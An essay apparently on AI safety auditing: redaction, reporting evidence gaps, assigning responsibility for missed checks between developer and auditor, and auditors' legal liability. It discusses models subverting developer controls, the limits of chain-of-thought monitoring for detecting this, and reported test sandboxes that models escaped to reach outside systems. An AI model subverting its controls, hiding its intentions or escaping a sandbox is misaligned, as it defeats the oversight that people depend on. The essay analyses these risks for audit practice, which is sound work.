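Trade secrets are a harder case. Developers spend heavily on training methods that a competitor could copy from a few paragraphs, and Anthropic argues that publishing some details would help rivals develop AI faster. Redaction can also increase what the auditor sees, because a developer with no right to redact would probably show the auditor less. Anthropic presents its arrangement as a bargain in which evaluators get deep access and in return give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk.

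The main argument against redaction is that the same information can be both a secret and evidence of danger. A person familiar with past dealings between the companies and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. For instance, the amount of computing power used to train a model interests competitors but also helps an auditor judge how far the model may exceed its predecessors.

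The developer also has a conflict of interest when it decides what counts as a secret. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. Different terms can be reasonable when the assessors do different work, but they make the reports harder to compare.

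Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners also keep much of what they learn secret, but they report to a public authority that can order the bank to change, and METR does not. Financial auditors publish an opinion but not their working papers, which a regulator's inspectors can read. Secrecy is easier to accept in both fields because someone outside the company and the audit firm can check the work.

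AI audits could come closer to this if a second auditor or a government institute read the unredacted report and stated publicly whether the redactions were justified. The developer would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets but would not have to publish them. Until such a reader exists, the developer should be able to redact only evidence in categories agreed in advance, and never the conclusion or the existence of a gap.

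### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors have formal rules for evidence they could not get. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow AS 3105, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use the international standard ISA 705. The rules have three main steps:

1. The auditor looks for another way to get the evidence. An auditor who missed the year-end stock count might count the stock later and work backwards through deliveries and sales.
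2. If that fails and the possible error is material, meaning large enough to affect a reader's decisions, the auditor gives a **qualified opinion**. It says that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects of the gap.
3. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor gives no opinion, which accountants call a **disclaimer**. Under ISA 705, effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or are fundamental to understanding them.

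The rules are stricter when the company causes the gap. Under AS 3105, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the company significantly restricts the audit. ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction and, if it refuses, to inform the people who oversee management. If the gap could be both material and pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practical and lawful.

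A gap can also result from circumstances such as a lack of time. METR and Redwood originally had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They got six in the end, over three visits, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Readers need to know that the researchers couldn't read everything themselves, even though OpenAI had given them the records.

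AI auditors can usefully distinguish between a qualified opinion and no opinion, as accountants do, but the accountants' threshold is harder to apply to AI. Financial auditors compare possible errors with figures such as profit, and they have established standards for what counts as sufficient evidence. AI auditors have no agreed standard for how many transcripts they must read before concluding that a model does not deceive its developer. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are a start, because they describe the evidence expected at each level. For now, the developer and auditor should write down what evidence each claim needs before the work begins, so that neither can lower the requirement after seeing what is available.

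A financial auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts may not also approve individual items in them, because readers might take this as approval of the accounts as a whole. AI auditors should be free to report on individual claims, since a sound finding about training is useful even if nobody could examine how the developer uses the model internally. They would have to say just as prominently that they reached no overall conclusion.

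The rule on restrictions by the client would also prevent many AI audits. Under international standards, a financial auditor must not accept an engagement whose terms would lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires the audit. Apollo knew from the start that OpenAI could withhold material on three grounds. If Apollo had refused because of this, the public would have learned nothing from the pilot. An auditor can reasonably accept such terms as long as the report doesn't present a limited assessment as approval of the whole company.

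The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally will not accept a company's annual accounts if the auditor qualified its opinion because evidence was missing, so listed companies have a strong reason to supply that evidence. AI developers face no equivalent consequence. California's rule requiring auditors to describe material gaps does not apply until 2029, and even then it will not stop a developer from releasing the model.

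### Three claims examined and one refused

Suppose an auditor assesses an invented system, Model M, against the four claims in Apollo's agreement: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue development safely.

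The auditor examines the first three. For the third, it reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from March to May and finds no attempt at subversion. For the fourth, it asks for experiments in which the developer prompted the model to subvert its controls and counted how often the chain of thought revealed this. The developer refuses, citing intellectual property. An overstated conclusion might read:

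> After four months of privileged access, the auditor found no evidence that Model M subverts its developer's controls. The auditor considers the risk of subversion low.

The first sentence is literally true, but it does not tell readers that the auditor lacked the evidence for one of the claims. The second gives an overall verdict that depends on all four. Neither sentence limits the finding to the months and records the auditor examined. A more accurate conclusion would be:

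> The auditor set out to assess four claims about Model M, using records from March to May. The training records support the claim that training did not reward subversion. The auditor's tests did not draw out subversion, and 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use contained no attempt that the auditor recognised. The auditor could not assess whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, because the developer refused to provide its detection experiments, citing intellectual property. The auditor therefore does not know how many attempts its tests and transcript review would have missed, and reaches no conclusion on the overall risk of subversion.

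The phrase "that the auditor recognised" matters because the missing fourth claim also weakens the third. If the auditor recognised every attempt, finding none in a sample of 3,000 would be good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, by the same formula used for spot checks of customer requests.

If the model attempts subversion in a share p of transcripts and the auditor recognises a share d of those attempts, the chance of finding at least one attempt in 3,000 transcripts is 1 − (1 − pd)³⁰⁰⁰. The lowest rate that a clean sample can rule out with 95% confidence therefore rises from about 0.1% to about 0.1% divided by d, which is 0.2% if the auditor recognises half the attempts and 1% if it recognises one in ten. The refused experiments would have helped the auditor estimate d. Without any estimate of d, the clean sample sets no useful limit on how often the model attempted subversion.

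In accountants' terms, the gap is pervasive for the overall claim that Model M does not subvert its developer, so the auditor should give no opinion on that claim. The gap barely affects the finding on training, which is based on the data and rewards rather than the model's account of its own reasoning. A single "except for" clause would be too mild, because readers would assume that the other three findings were unaffected.

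The auditor might still be able to supply the missing evidence itself. If the contract lets it query the model and read its raw chain of thought, it could prompt Model M to subvert its controls in a contained test and count how often the reasoning reveals the attempt. Its estimate might be less precise than the developer's, and a model told to misbehave may reason more openly than one that misbehaves unprompted. If the estimate met the standard the parties had agreed for the fourth claim, the auditor could reach a conclusion on that claim, but should still report the developer's refusal.

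## Deciding whether responsibility for a missed check is shared

A report that names a missed check may not make clear who was responsible for missing it. In the Model M example, the developer was clearly responsible, because the auditor asked for the detection experiments and the developer refused. Responsibility would be less clear if the auditor had never asked for the experiments, the developer had never offered them, and the contract had not mentioned them. Each party could then truthfully say that it could not have done the check alone.

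### An excuse that clears everyone

Consider again the claim that a model gives no material help with chemical weapons even without its refusals. Suppose the developer never supplied a helpful-only model, the auditor never supplied its secret questions, and the developer published the claim anyway. The developer might defend itself like this:

1. The check needed the auditor's questions, so I could not do it alone.
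2. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
3. So I had no duty to do the check.
4. A party fails only if it neglects a duty, so I did not fail.

The auditor can give the same defence, replacing "the auditor's questions" with "the developer's model". If the defence excuses one of them, it excuses both, which would mean that neither failed, even though they could have done the check together. By the same reasoning, a developer that closed its own testing team, and so turned a check it could do alone into a joint task, would no longer have a duty to do the check.

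Philosophers call the second step "ought implies can", and most of them accept it. The mistakes are in the other steps. The first step is about what the developer could do alone, but the third step drops the word "alone". A pianist cannot play a duet alone, but that does not excuse her from turning up to the concert. The fourth step assumes that the developer's only possible duty was to complete the check, when it could also have had a duty to do its own part.

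Political theorists call a similar difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes how hard it is to hold any one official responsible for a government decision when many officials contributed to it. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the group as a whole, but Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask what each person causally contributed and whether they acted by choice, and then to examine the excuses that go with each question.

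The usual answers are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame the process, and both suit an audit even less well. Nobody is in charge of both the developer and the auditor. Saying that the audit process failed may be true, but neither company would know from that what to fix.

### A duty that the two parties hold together

One reply to the excuse is that the developer and the auditor had a duty as a pair. The philosopher Virginia Held argued for such duties in a 1970 essay on whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In her example, seven strangers are in a subway car, and one attacks and kills another over several minutes while the other five watch. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more together very probably could have, without serious injury. Held concludes that the five are to blame together.

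Hans Bernhard Schmid adds that strangers who never teamed up can still be a proper target for blame if they had the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. A developer and an auditor usually meet this condition more easily than passengers in a subway car, because they have a contract, weeks to plan, and a list of what each holds.

In *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher explains in more detail when such a duty exists. She starts from "joint necessity", which applies to any task that takes at least two people. It is strict if everyone available has to take part, and wide if more people are available than the task needs. Joint necessity is strict for a check that depends on one institute's classified questions. If several auditors could write good enough questions, it is wide on the auditors' side, and the check can go ahead without any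 one of them. The check still always needs the developer, because nobody else has the weights.

Schwenkenbecher argues that two parties jointly hold a duty when each has reason to believe that the joint option is morally the best one and to work out its own part from that option. Each must also be free of weightier duties and undue burdens, and the two must be able to do the task together. This means being able to combine their actions on purpose, not just by luck, so ignorance of what the other party could contribute can remove the ability, and with it the duty.

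Capable parties often do nothing because each considers only how to respond to the other. A developer might reason that it should provide a helpful-only model if the auditor asks for one, and that it has nothing to do until then. The auditor might likewise be waiting for an offer, and both would be acting consistently. Schwenkenbecher contrasts this with "we-reasoning", which starts from the best thing the parties could do together. A developer that reasons this way sees that the best outcome is a completed check, which needs a helpful-only model, so it should prepare one and tell the auditor.

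Schwenkenbecher and others, including Felix Pinkert in a 2014 paper, defend jointly held duties. One objection is that a duty is supposed to guide somebody's decision, and a pair of companies has no mind with which to make one. Collins develops this objection in *Abilities and Obligations*. She accepts that people can have an ability together without forming an agent. For example, a pianist and a flautist who have never met are able to play a duet. But she denies that a large group such as "humanity" can have a duty, because it cannot make decisions.

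Collins limits her argument to large groups, so it does not settle the case of two companies. Under the test she adopts, a group becomes an agent when there is a commitment to reach one consistent set of beliefs and aims for the whole group. A developer and its auditor should never pass that test, because an auditor that committed itself to agreeing with the developer would have given up its independence. If Collins's argument extends to pairs, the developer and auditor in a good audit will be among the clearest examples of pairs that have no duties as a pair.

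Another objection is that a joint duty is unnecessary if all it ever produces is a duty for each party to do its part, because those individual duties could stand without it. Schwenkenbecher answers with an example in which three people are standing near a heavy table that exactly two people can lift. It can't be true that all three should lift, and there is no basis for choosing which two should. She therefore gives the duty to all three together, and they have to work out who lifts. Three qualified auditors and one developer are in much the same position. Critics of joint duties have to accept that nobody had a duty to bring about the result itself, and Schwenkenbecher reports that one critic, Holly Lawford-Smith, accepts this.

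Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) is about loose groups of people and sets aside the obligations of organisations. Extending the theory to companies also seems reasonable, since two companies with lawyers and project managers can coordinate better than ten passers-by. But the joint duty is of limited use for judging an audit, because it supports the view that something went wrong between the parties without showing which of them should have done what by when.

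### Duties that each party can carry out alone

The other reply avoids the dispute over group duties. Even if neither party had a duty to complete the check, each had duties that it could carry out without the other's help. In *Group Duties*, Collins defends a general duty of this kind for individuals. When no better-placed group can meet a moral demand, people should be responsive to one another, with the aim of producing the outcome or forming a group that can.

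In an audit, four such duties matter most. The auditor should ask for what the check needs, in writing and early enough to use it. The developer should offer what it knows to be relevant, because an auditor cannot ask for a checkpoint it doesn't know exists. Each should prepare its own part of the check, which for the chemical-weapon claim means the helpful-only model for the developer and the secret questions for the auditor. If the check still does not happen, each should disclose that to anyone relying on the claim.

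The first step of the excuse is false for all of these duties. A developer cannot run the test without the questions, but it can still email the auditor to offer the model.

Preparation is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a party can lose an ability it once had. A developer that deletes a checkpoint in March cannot supply it in June. Its excuse looks sound if we consider only what it could do in June, but it could easily have kept the file in March. Any statement of the developer's duty therefore has to specify when the duty applies.

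A party might neglect its duty to ask for a check that the other side would have refused. According to *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), a partner's unwillingness excuses a party from its share of a joint venture, provided that the party was genuinely willing to do its share if the partner did. When everyone is unwilling, nobody can use the others as an excuse. An auditor that was privately unwilling to run the test is therefore not excused by learning later that the developer would have refused.

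An auditor's willingness to do a check is hard to observe directly, but its preparation is evidence of it. An auditor that wrote its questions, reserved specialists' time and sent a dated request has shown that it meant to do the check, while a one-line message on the last Friday of the audit is much weaker evidence.

What a party must do to fulfill these duties depends on the stakes. The harm in the example is that people rely on an untested claim about chemical weapons, so an email from the auditor may not be enough. Schwenkenbecher argues that when a problem is pressing enough, a conscientious person faced with unwilling partners should try to win them over before giving up. For an auditor, that could mean taking a refused request to the developer's executives or board committee, as Transluce's terms with OpenAI allow.

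Sometimes both parties ask, offer and prepare properly and the check still does not happen, perhaps because a test system breaks down in the final week. Neither party is at fault in that case, because each did its part. The fact that the check needed both of them would not by itself excuse either one. They still have to tell readers that the check was not done.

### Measuring how much each omission mattered

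The four duties help to show whether a party fell short, but not how much difference its omission made. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a numerical measure of that difference. They begin with the ordinary test for a cause, which asks whether the outcome would have changed if the party had acted differently. That test fails when a candidate wins an election 11–0, because changing any single vote would not change the result, and so no voter would count as a cause of it.

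Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how far the actual situation was from one in which the party's act would have been decisive. They define the degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this party's act would have made the difference. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before one more switch would change the winner. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so k would be 0 and each of them would score 1. A party whose act was not a cause at all scores 0.

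The definition also applies to audits. Let D be 1 if the developer does its part and 0 if it does not, and let A be the same for the auditor. A joint task is complete only if D and A are both 1. A check that either party could do is complete if at least one of D and A is 1. The outcome to explain is that nobody completed the check.

| Kind of check | What happened | Developer's score | Auditor's score |
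|---|---|---|---|
| Joint task | Neither party did its part | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Joint task | The auditor was ready and the developer refused | 1 | 0 |
| Joint task | The developer was ready and the auditor did nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Either party could do it | Neither did it | 1 | 1 |

If both parties omitted their part of a joint task, the developer could not have completed the check by changing only its own conduct. The auditor would also have had to change, so k is 1 and the developer scores 1/2. The auditor scores 1/2 for the same reason. If the auditor was ready but the developer did not cooperate, the developer's cooperation alone would have completed the check, so the developer scores 1. In that case the auditor had done its part and did not contribute to the gap.

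Fully accepting the inability excuse would put a zero in both columns of the first row. Under the measure, each party scores lower than it would if the other had been ready, but still above zero.

The last row may seem surprising, because two parties that neglected a check either could have done score higher than two that neglected a joint task. They score higher because either could have prevented the gap alone. The scores in that row add up to 2, and those of the eleven voters add up to 11/6, so they are not percentages of a whole. A high score for one party does not reduce the other's, and the scores are not suitable for dividing a bill.

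### Adding what each party believed

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, including facts that a party could not have known. Chockler and Halpern account for beliefs with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the party's average degree of responsibility across all the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

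A firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame. None of the marksmen knows who has them. When they shoot and the prisoner dies, the one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

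Now take an auditor who did not ask for a helpful-only model because it thought the developer was 80% likely to refuse. If the developer would have agreed, the auditor's silence was the only obstacle, and its score is 1. If the developer would have refused, both parties were standing in the way, and its score is 1/2. The auditor's degree of blame is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

In general, if the auditor put the chance of refusal at p, its blame is 1 − p/2. The blame falls as p rises, but only to one half when the auditor was certain of a refusal. This fits the argument about unwilling partners, because an auditor that never asked has not shown that it was willing.

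A party could try to lower its degree of blame by claiming that it expected the other to refuse. Chockler and Halpern point out that in legal arguments, what a person should have known may matter more than what they believed. They give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor actually believed, but high given what the medical literature said and a blood-pressure test would have revealed. If the developer had publicly promised such models to qualified auditors, the auditor should perhaps have put the chance of refusal at 10%, which raises its degree of blame to 0.95.

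### What the scores leave out

Chockler and Halpern designed their measures to ignore a person's intentions and alternatives, though they acknowledge that moral judgements seem to need both. These omissions matter for audits.

First, the score does not account for duty. Suppose that any of five auditors could have written the questions for the chemical-weapon test, and that neither they nor the developer did anything. Each auditor scores 1/2, because any one of them could have completed the check if the developer had been ready. But the developer had hired only one of the five. The other four had no contract and may not have known that the audit was taking place. Something other than the formula therefore has to establish whose job the check was.

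The measure also ignores intent. A developer that refuses access because it expects a bad result scores 1, and so does one that refuses because it honestly fears a leak. Nor does the measure account for how much money or work the check would have required. A developer that would have had to spend millions of dollars on a secure facility also scores 1, and an auditor whose share of the work was a single email would get the same 1/2 as a developer whose share was six months of engineering.

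The scores also depend on how the analyst describes the situation. Chockler and Halpern show this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a simple description, but it can be 1 in a description that records whose rock hit. The scores can also change if an analyst splits the developer's part of a joint task into supplying a model, switching off the classifiers and opening the records. If neither party did anything, the auditor's act would matter only after three other changes, so the auditor's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4. It is safer to count each party's whole contribution as one change.

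Given these limits, the scores are most useful for ruling out bad arguments, such as "we both failed, so it was half my fault" when either party could have done the check. A score of 1 does not establish that a party deserves punishment.

### A procedure

The duties and the scores can be combined in six steps.

1. Name the safety claim, the missing check, and the last date on which the check could still have supported the claim.
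2. Ask whether the two parties together could have done the check by that date. If not, find out what stood in the way and who put it there.
3. Record what each party asked for, offered and prepared, with dates.
4. Work out each party's degree of responsibility, and its degree of blame given what it should have believed.
5. Correct the result for duty, intent and cost.
6. Judge separately what each party told the people who relied on the claim.

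The fifth step can change the verdict. A developer that refuses because the requested access would expose its customers' medical records is still the cause of the gap, and it should be ready to explain why it refused. But if no safer form of access was available at a reasonable cost, it did nothing wrong by refusing, though it loses the right to make the claim that the check would have supported.

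### Six cases

The table gives the usual result for six situations that come up in audits of closed models.

| Situation | Developer's score for the gap | Auditor's score for the gap | Usual verdict on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses lawful access | 1 | 0 | Developer responsible, though the refusal may be justified |
| Auditor does not use access offered in time | 0 | 1 | Auditor responsible |
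| Both stay silent | 1/2, or 1 if speaking up would have been enough | The same | Both responsible |
| The law forbids access | 0 | 0 | Neither, unless one of them helped create the barrier |
| No technical method exists | 0 | 0 | Neither, unless one of them made the method impossible |
| Parties agree a narrow scope, then give broad assurance | Depends on who narrowed the scope | Depends on who narrowed the scope | Often neither, but the assurance is a separate failure |

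**Lawful access refused.** The auditor has no share of the responsibility only if it made a usable request. An auditor that asks for "all relevant material" and never mentions the helpful-only model has not done its part. Signing a contract that permits a refusal does not by itself make the auditor responsible for one. If Apollo Research had turned down OpenAI's terms, for example, the same checks would still have gone undone. Apollo would share responsibility only if it could have negotiated better terms and did not try.

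**Access offered but not used.** The developer gets its zero only if the offer was real. An auditor that receives the records on its last visit, as METR and Redwood Research did with their most complete set of transcripts from OpenAI, may have no time to read them properly. Late access falls between an offer and a refusal, and the dates in the third step of the procedure show roughly where. If the offer came in good time but the auditor was short of staff, the auditor is responsible for the gap even though it acted in good faith, because it could have accepted a smaller job.

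When neither party proposes a check, whether each scores 1/2 or 1 depends on how the other would have responded. If both would have refused, the check needed both to change, so each scores 1/2. If both would have agreed, a single message from either would have started the check, so each scores 1. Silence is therefore a more serious failure when both parties were willing. The duty to speak first should normally fall on the party that knows something the other does not. The auditor knows what evidence the claim needs, and the developer knows what evidence exists.

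**Access forbidden by law.** This verdict applies only when the law forbade access outright. If the developer could have waived the barrier, not doing so counts as an ordinary refusal. If the law allowed access under conditions, responsibility depends on which party failed to try to meet them.

The zero here comes from ruling out a change in the law as unreasonable to imagine. Without that restriction, if the law, the developer and the auditor all blocked the check, the formula would give each party 1/3, because two other things would have had to change before either party's cooperation mattered. Chockler and Halpern discuss a restriction of this kind, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the definition of a cause to account for what is normal and typical. An analyst who rules out a change in the law should say so, because a company that has spent years lobbying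 to keep that law may not deserve a zero.

If no technical method exists for a check, neither party is at fault for missing it. For example, nobody can yet prove that a large model will never deceive its developer, but the developer is at fault if it makes that claim anyway. Both parties should be careful when they say that no method exists, because this can mean that none is known, that a method works only on small models, or that it would be expensive. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving which model produced an answer, works only for certain models and is expensive to run. A developer that declines to use it is making a decision about cost, which may well be reasonable.

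An audit with a narrow scope can be respectable. If Transluce examines a handful of OpenAI's models in six weeks, nobody has failed merely because the rest went untested, but it would be a failure to present the result as a finding about OpenAI's models in general.

That presentation is a separate outcome with its own scores. If the auditor writes an overbroad conclusion and readers see it only because the developer publishes it, either party could have prevented the harm, so each scores 1. If the auditor's report is careful but the developer's press release is not, the developer scores 1 and the auditor 0. The auditor may then have a duty to correct the press release, so it has a reason not to sign a contract that would prevent it from doing so.

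### Who created the limit, and who hid the gap

Several verdicts in the table change if one party helped create the obstacle. In those cases, the score should be based on the act that created it. The developer that deleted its checkpoint in March cannot help a willing auditor in June. But the deletion was the only thing that prevented the check, so the developer's degree of responsibility is 1.

A developer can also create limits on the available methods. If its training has taught a model to stop writing down bad intentions, the developer could later say that no method exists for finding out what the model intended. That might be true, but it would be a result of the developer's own training decisions.

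An auditor can also create limits, by promising more than its staff can do or agreeing to a deadline that leaves no time for the hardest test. Many limits are the work of both parties, since both must agree to the contract. An analyst should then look at who proposed the restrictive term, who could have refused it, and what the consequences of refusing would have been. A nonprofit evaluator that depends on the developer for access usually had less choice than the developer, though it could at least have asked for a better term.

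Some limits are nobody's fault. If a developer deletes old checkpoints on a published schedule, before any auditor has shown interest in them, it may have had no reason to expect that anyone would need them. Its degree of responsibility is still 1, but its degree of blame is lower, and storage costs might justify the policy. Deleting the checkpoints after a request or a serious incident would be much harder to justify.

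Responsibility for hiding a missed check is easier to assign than responsibility for missing it. A joint check requires both the developer and the auditor, but either can usually tell the truth alone about whether it was done. A party that hides a missed check can therefore hardly ever claim that it was unable to do otherwise. An auditor with no responsibility for a missing test can still be fully responsible for a report that implies the test took place.

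The main exception is an auditor bound to silence by contract. Even that auditor can usually decline to give an opinion, or word its conclusion so narrowly that readers can see what is missing. If the contract forbids both, the auditor's mistake was accepting terms that kept it from reporting honestly. The developer that insisted on those terms shares responsibility for the concealment, whatever its reasons for refusing the test.

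Protecting secrets rarely justifies hiding a gap in an audit. A report can state that "the auditor could not test the model's knowledge of certain chemical agents" without revealing any secret, and readers will then know that the developer's claim about those agents has no independent support.

### The misconfigured test environments

The breaches in Irregular's hacking tests involved two missed checks. The simpler one was to confirm that the sandbox had no internet access before the model started work. Either company could have done this check alone and neither did, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and cannot excuse itself by saying it was unable to do the check.

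Anthropic's statement that it would treat the responsibility as its own fits this result. Meta's statement blaming Irregular fits less well, because Irregular's error does not reduce Meta's score if Meta could also have run a short trial.

Beliefs matter more when either party could do a check alone than when both must act together. One party's omission then matters only if the other also omits the check, so its degree of blame equals the probability it assigned to the other not doing the check. For example, if Anthropic had been 95% sure (an invented figure, since it has not published one) that Irregular had tested the connection, its degree of blame would be only 0.05. But how sure Anthropic should have been matters more than how sure it was. Anthropic was telling its models in writing that they had no internet access, so it had good reason to confirm this, and no public account mentions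 a confirmation from Irregular. Irregular had even less reason to rely on Anthropic, its customer, because Irregular controlled the network.

The harder check, whether a capable model could escape from a sandbox that looked closed, was a joint task. If neither company proposed it, each scores at least 1/2, and 1 if the other would have agreed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to do this check, which suggests that it would not have resisted an earlier proposal much.

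The UK AI Security Institute wrote the task and ran the machines. It didn't need a developer's help to set up live monitoring or to tell the agents to leave real people alone, so it scores 1 for those omissions. Anthropic also scores 1 if a warning would have led the institute to pause its tests and Anthropic gave none when it stopped its own cyber evaluations.

Disclosure has to be judged separately for Google and Irregular. Irregular's mistake may explain how Gemini reached three companies' systems, but Google itself decided not to announce the breaches.

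## Legal liability of developers and auditors

If a missed check lets a model break into a company's systems, a court may have to decide whether the developer, the auditor or both should pay for the repairs. The degrees of responsibility in the previous section cannot settle this, because they are not shares of a whole. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI safety auditor's liability, so the closest guides are cases about accountants, product certifiers and safety inspectors.

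### How courts divide a loss

Liability between the developer and the auditor depends first on their contract, which states what work the auditor promised and may cap the damages either side can claim from the other. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 lets a company cap its financial auditor's liability if the shareholders agree and the cap is fair and reasonable. A contractual cap binds only the parties to the contract, so if Anthropic and Irregular had agreed one, it would not limit what the organisations hacked in their tests could claim.

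People outside the contract usually have to sue for negligence. In England and the US states, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. Financial auditors rarely owe that duty to outsiders. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a balance sheet that accountants had carelessly certified. New York's highest court refused to make the accountants liable for negligence to everyone who might read their certificate, but allowed a claim against them for fraud.

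English law reached a similar position in *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990). The House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. For such a duty to exist, the harm must be foreseeable, the relationship must be close enough, and imposing the duty must be fair, just and reasonable. The Lords also considered the audit's purpose, which was to let shareholders supervise the directors, not to advise buyers.

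California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes it slightly easier for outsiders to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court limited ordinary negligence claims to the auditor's client, but it allowed people whom the auditor specifically intended to influence to sue over careless false statements. An AI auditor that writes a report for a named insurer or customer is therefore more exposed to lawsuits than one that publishes for the public.

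All three cases concern lost money, and courts are more willing to impose liability for physical injury. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it. The aircraft could not legally fly without his approval, so he had control over the danger. An AI auditor has less control, because even the Illinois Act does not require a developer to pass an audit before releasing a model. Someone injured by a chemical weapon would still have a better case against a careless auditor than the lender had in *Ultramares*.

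The injured person must also prove that a careful audit would have prevented the harm. This is especially hard when the audit requires both parties to act, because the developer might have refused to take part in the decisive test or released the model regardless of what the auditor found.

If the developer and the auditor are both liable but one cannot pay, the liability rule determines how much the victim can collect from the other. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from either party, which may then seek a contribution from the other. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. Suppose a victim suffers $10 million in damage, the court finds the developer 80% at fault and the auditor 20%, and the developer is insolvent. The auditor would owe the victim the full $10 million under joint and several liability, but only $2 million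 under proportionate liability.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Auditor pays |
|---|---|---|
| England | Joint and several liability | $10 million |
| California | Joint for economic loss, proportionate for pain and suffering | $6.8 million |
| Illinois | Joint for medical costs; proportionate for the rest if the defendant is less than 25% at fault | $3.6 million |
| Florida | Proportionate for most negligence claims | $2 million |

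In Illinois, an auditor found 25% at fault instead of 20% could owe the full $10 million in damages, so a small difference in how a court views the audit could determine whether a nonprofit auditor survives.

An auditor may also argue that the company deceived it. This defence is strong in New York, where the state's highest court held in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010) that a company whose managers committed fraud generally cannot recover from outside advisers who negligently failed to notice the fraud. English courts are less receptive to it. In 2019 the High Court held the accounting firm Grant Thornton liable to its client AssetCo even though AssetCo's managers had lied to the firm, but reduced the damages by a quarter to reflect AssetCo's own fault.

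An auditor can defend itself by showing that the company lied to it, but only against that company or someone suing in its place. If an injured outsider sues, the auditor must show that it took reasonable care and that a competent auditor would also have missed the lie.

### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland: when a certifier must look further

In Germany in 2008, Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), French authorities found in 2010 that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Schmitt had the implants removed, and the manufacturer became insolvent.

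She then sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, which the manufacturer had appointed to audit its quality system for European certification. Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that she claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had examined the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices.

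According to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, the EU court ruled that the medical devices directive placed no general obligation on certifiers to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take steps to ensure that the manufacturer followed the rules.

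The court also held that the role of certifiers is to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide whether patients could sue a certifier directly (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

National courts then reached different results:

- **Germany, June 2017.** The Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim, because the lower courts had found no sign that should have made TÜV suspicious.
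- **France, October 2018.** The Court of Cassation overturned an appeal ruling in TÜV's favour and ordered a new hearing.
- **Germany, February 2020.** In a health insurer's case, the Federal Court of Justice held that the rules for certifiers protect patients and can support a claim for damages. It sent the case back to a lower court.
- **France, May 2021.** The Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable for negligence.

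The French and German courts applied the same directive to the same manufacturer, so the outcome depended largely on what each court thought TÜV should have noticed. An AI auditor faces the same uncertainty about what a court will think it should have noticed. METR questioned a doubtful answer from Anthropic about training pressure on the chain of thought, which is the kind of follow-up the *Schmitt* rule requires of certifiers. An auditor that noticed a similar problem and dropped it would be in a weaker legal position than one that never had access to the relevant records.

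Tying liability to what auditors see could give them a reason to look at less. The EU reduced this problem for medical devices with a 2017 regulation that requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. No comparable rule specifies how much AI auditors must inspect, so a court would probably start with the contract and the auditor's own published methods.

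### Wirecard: two firms and the same missing evidence

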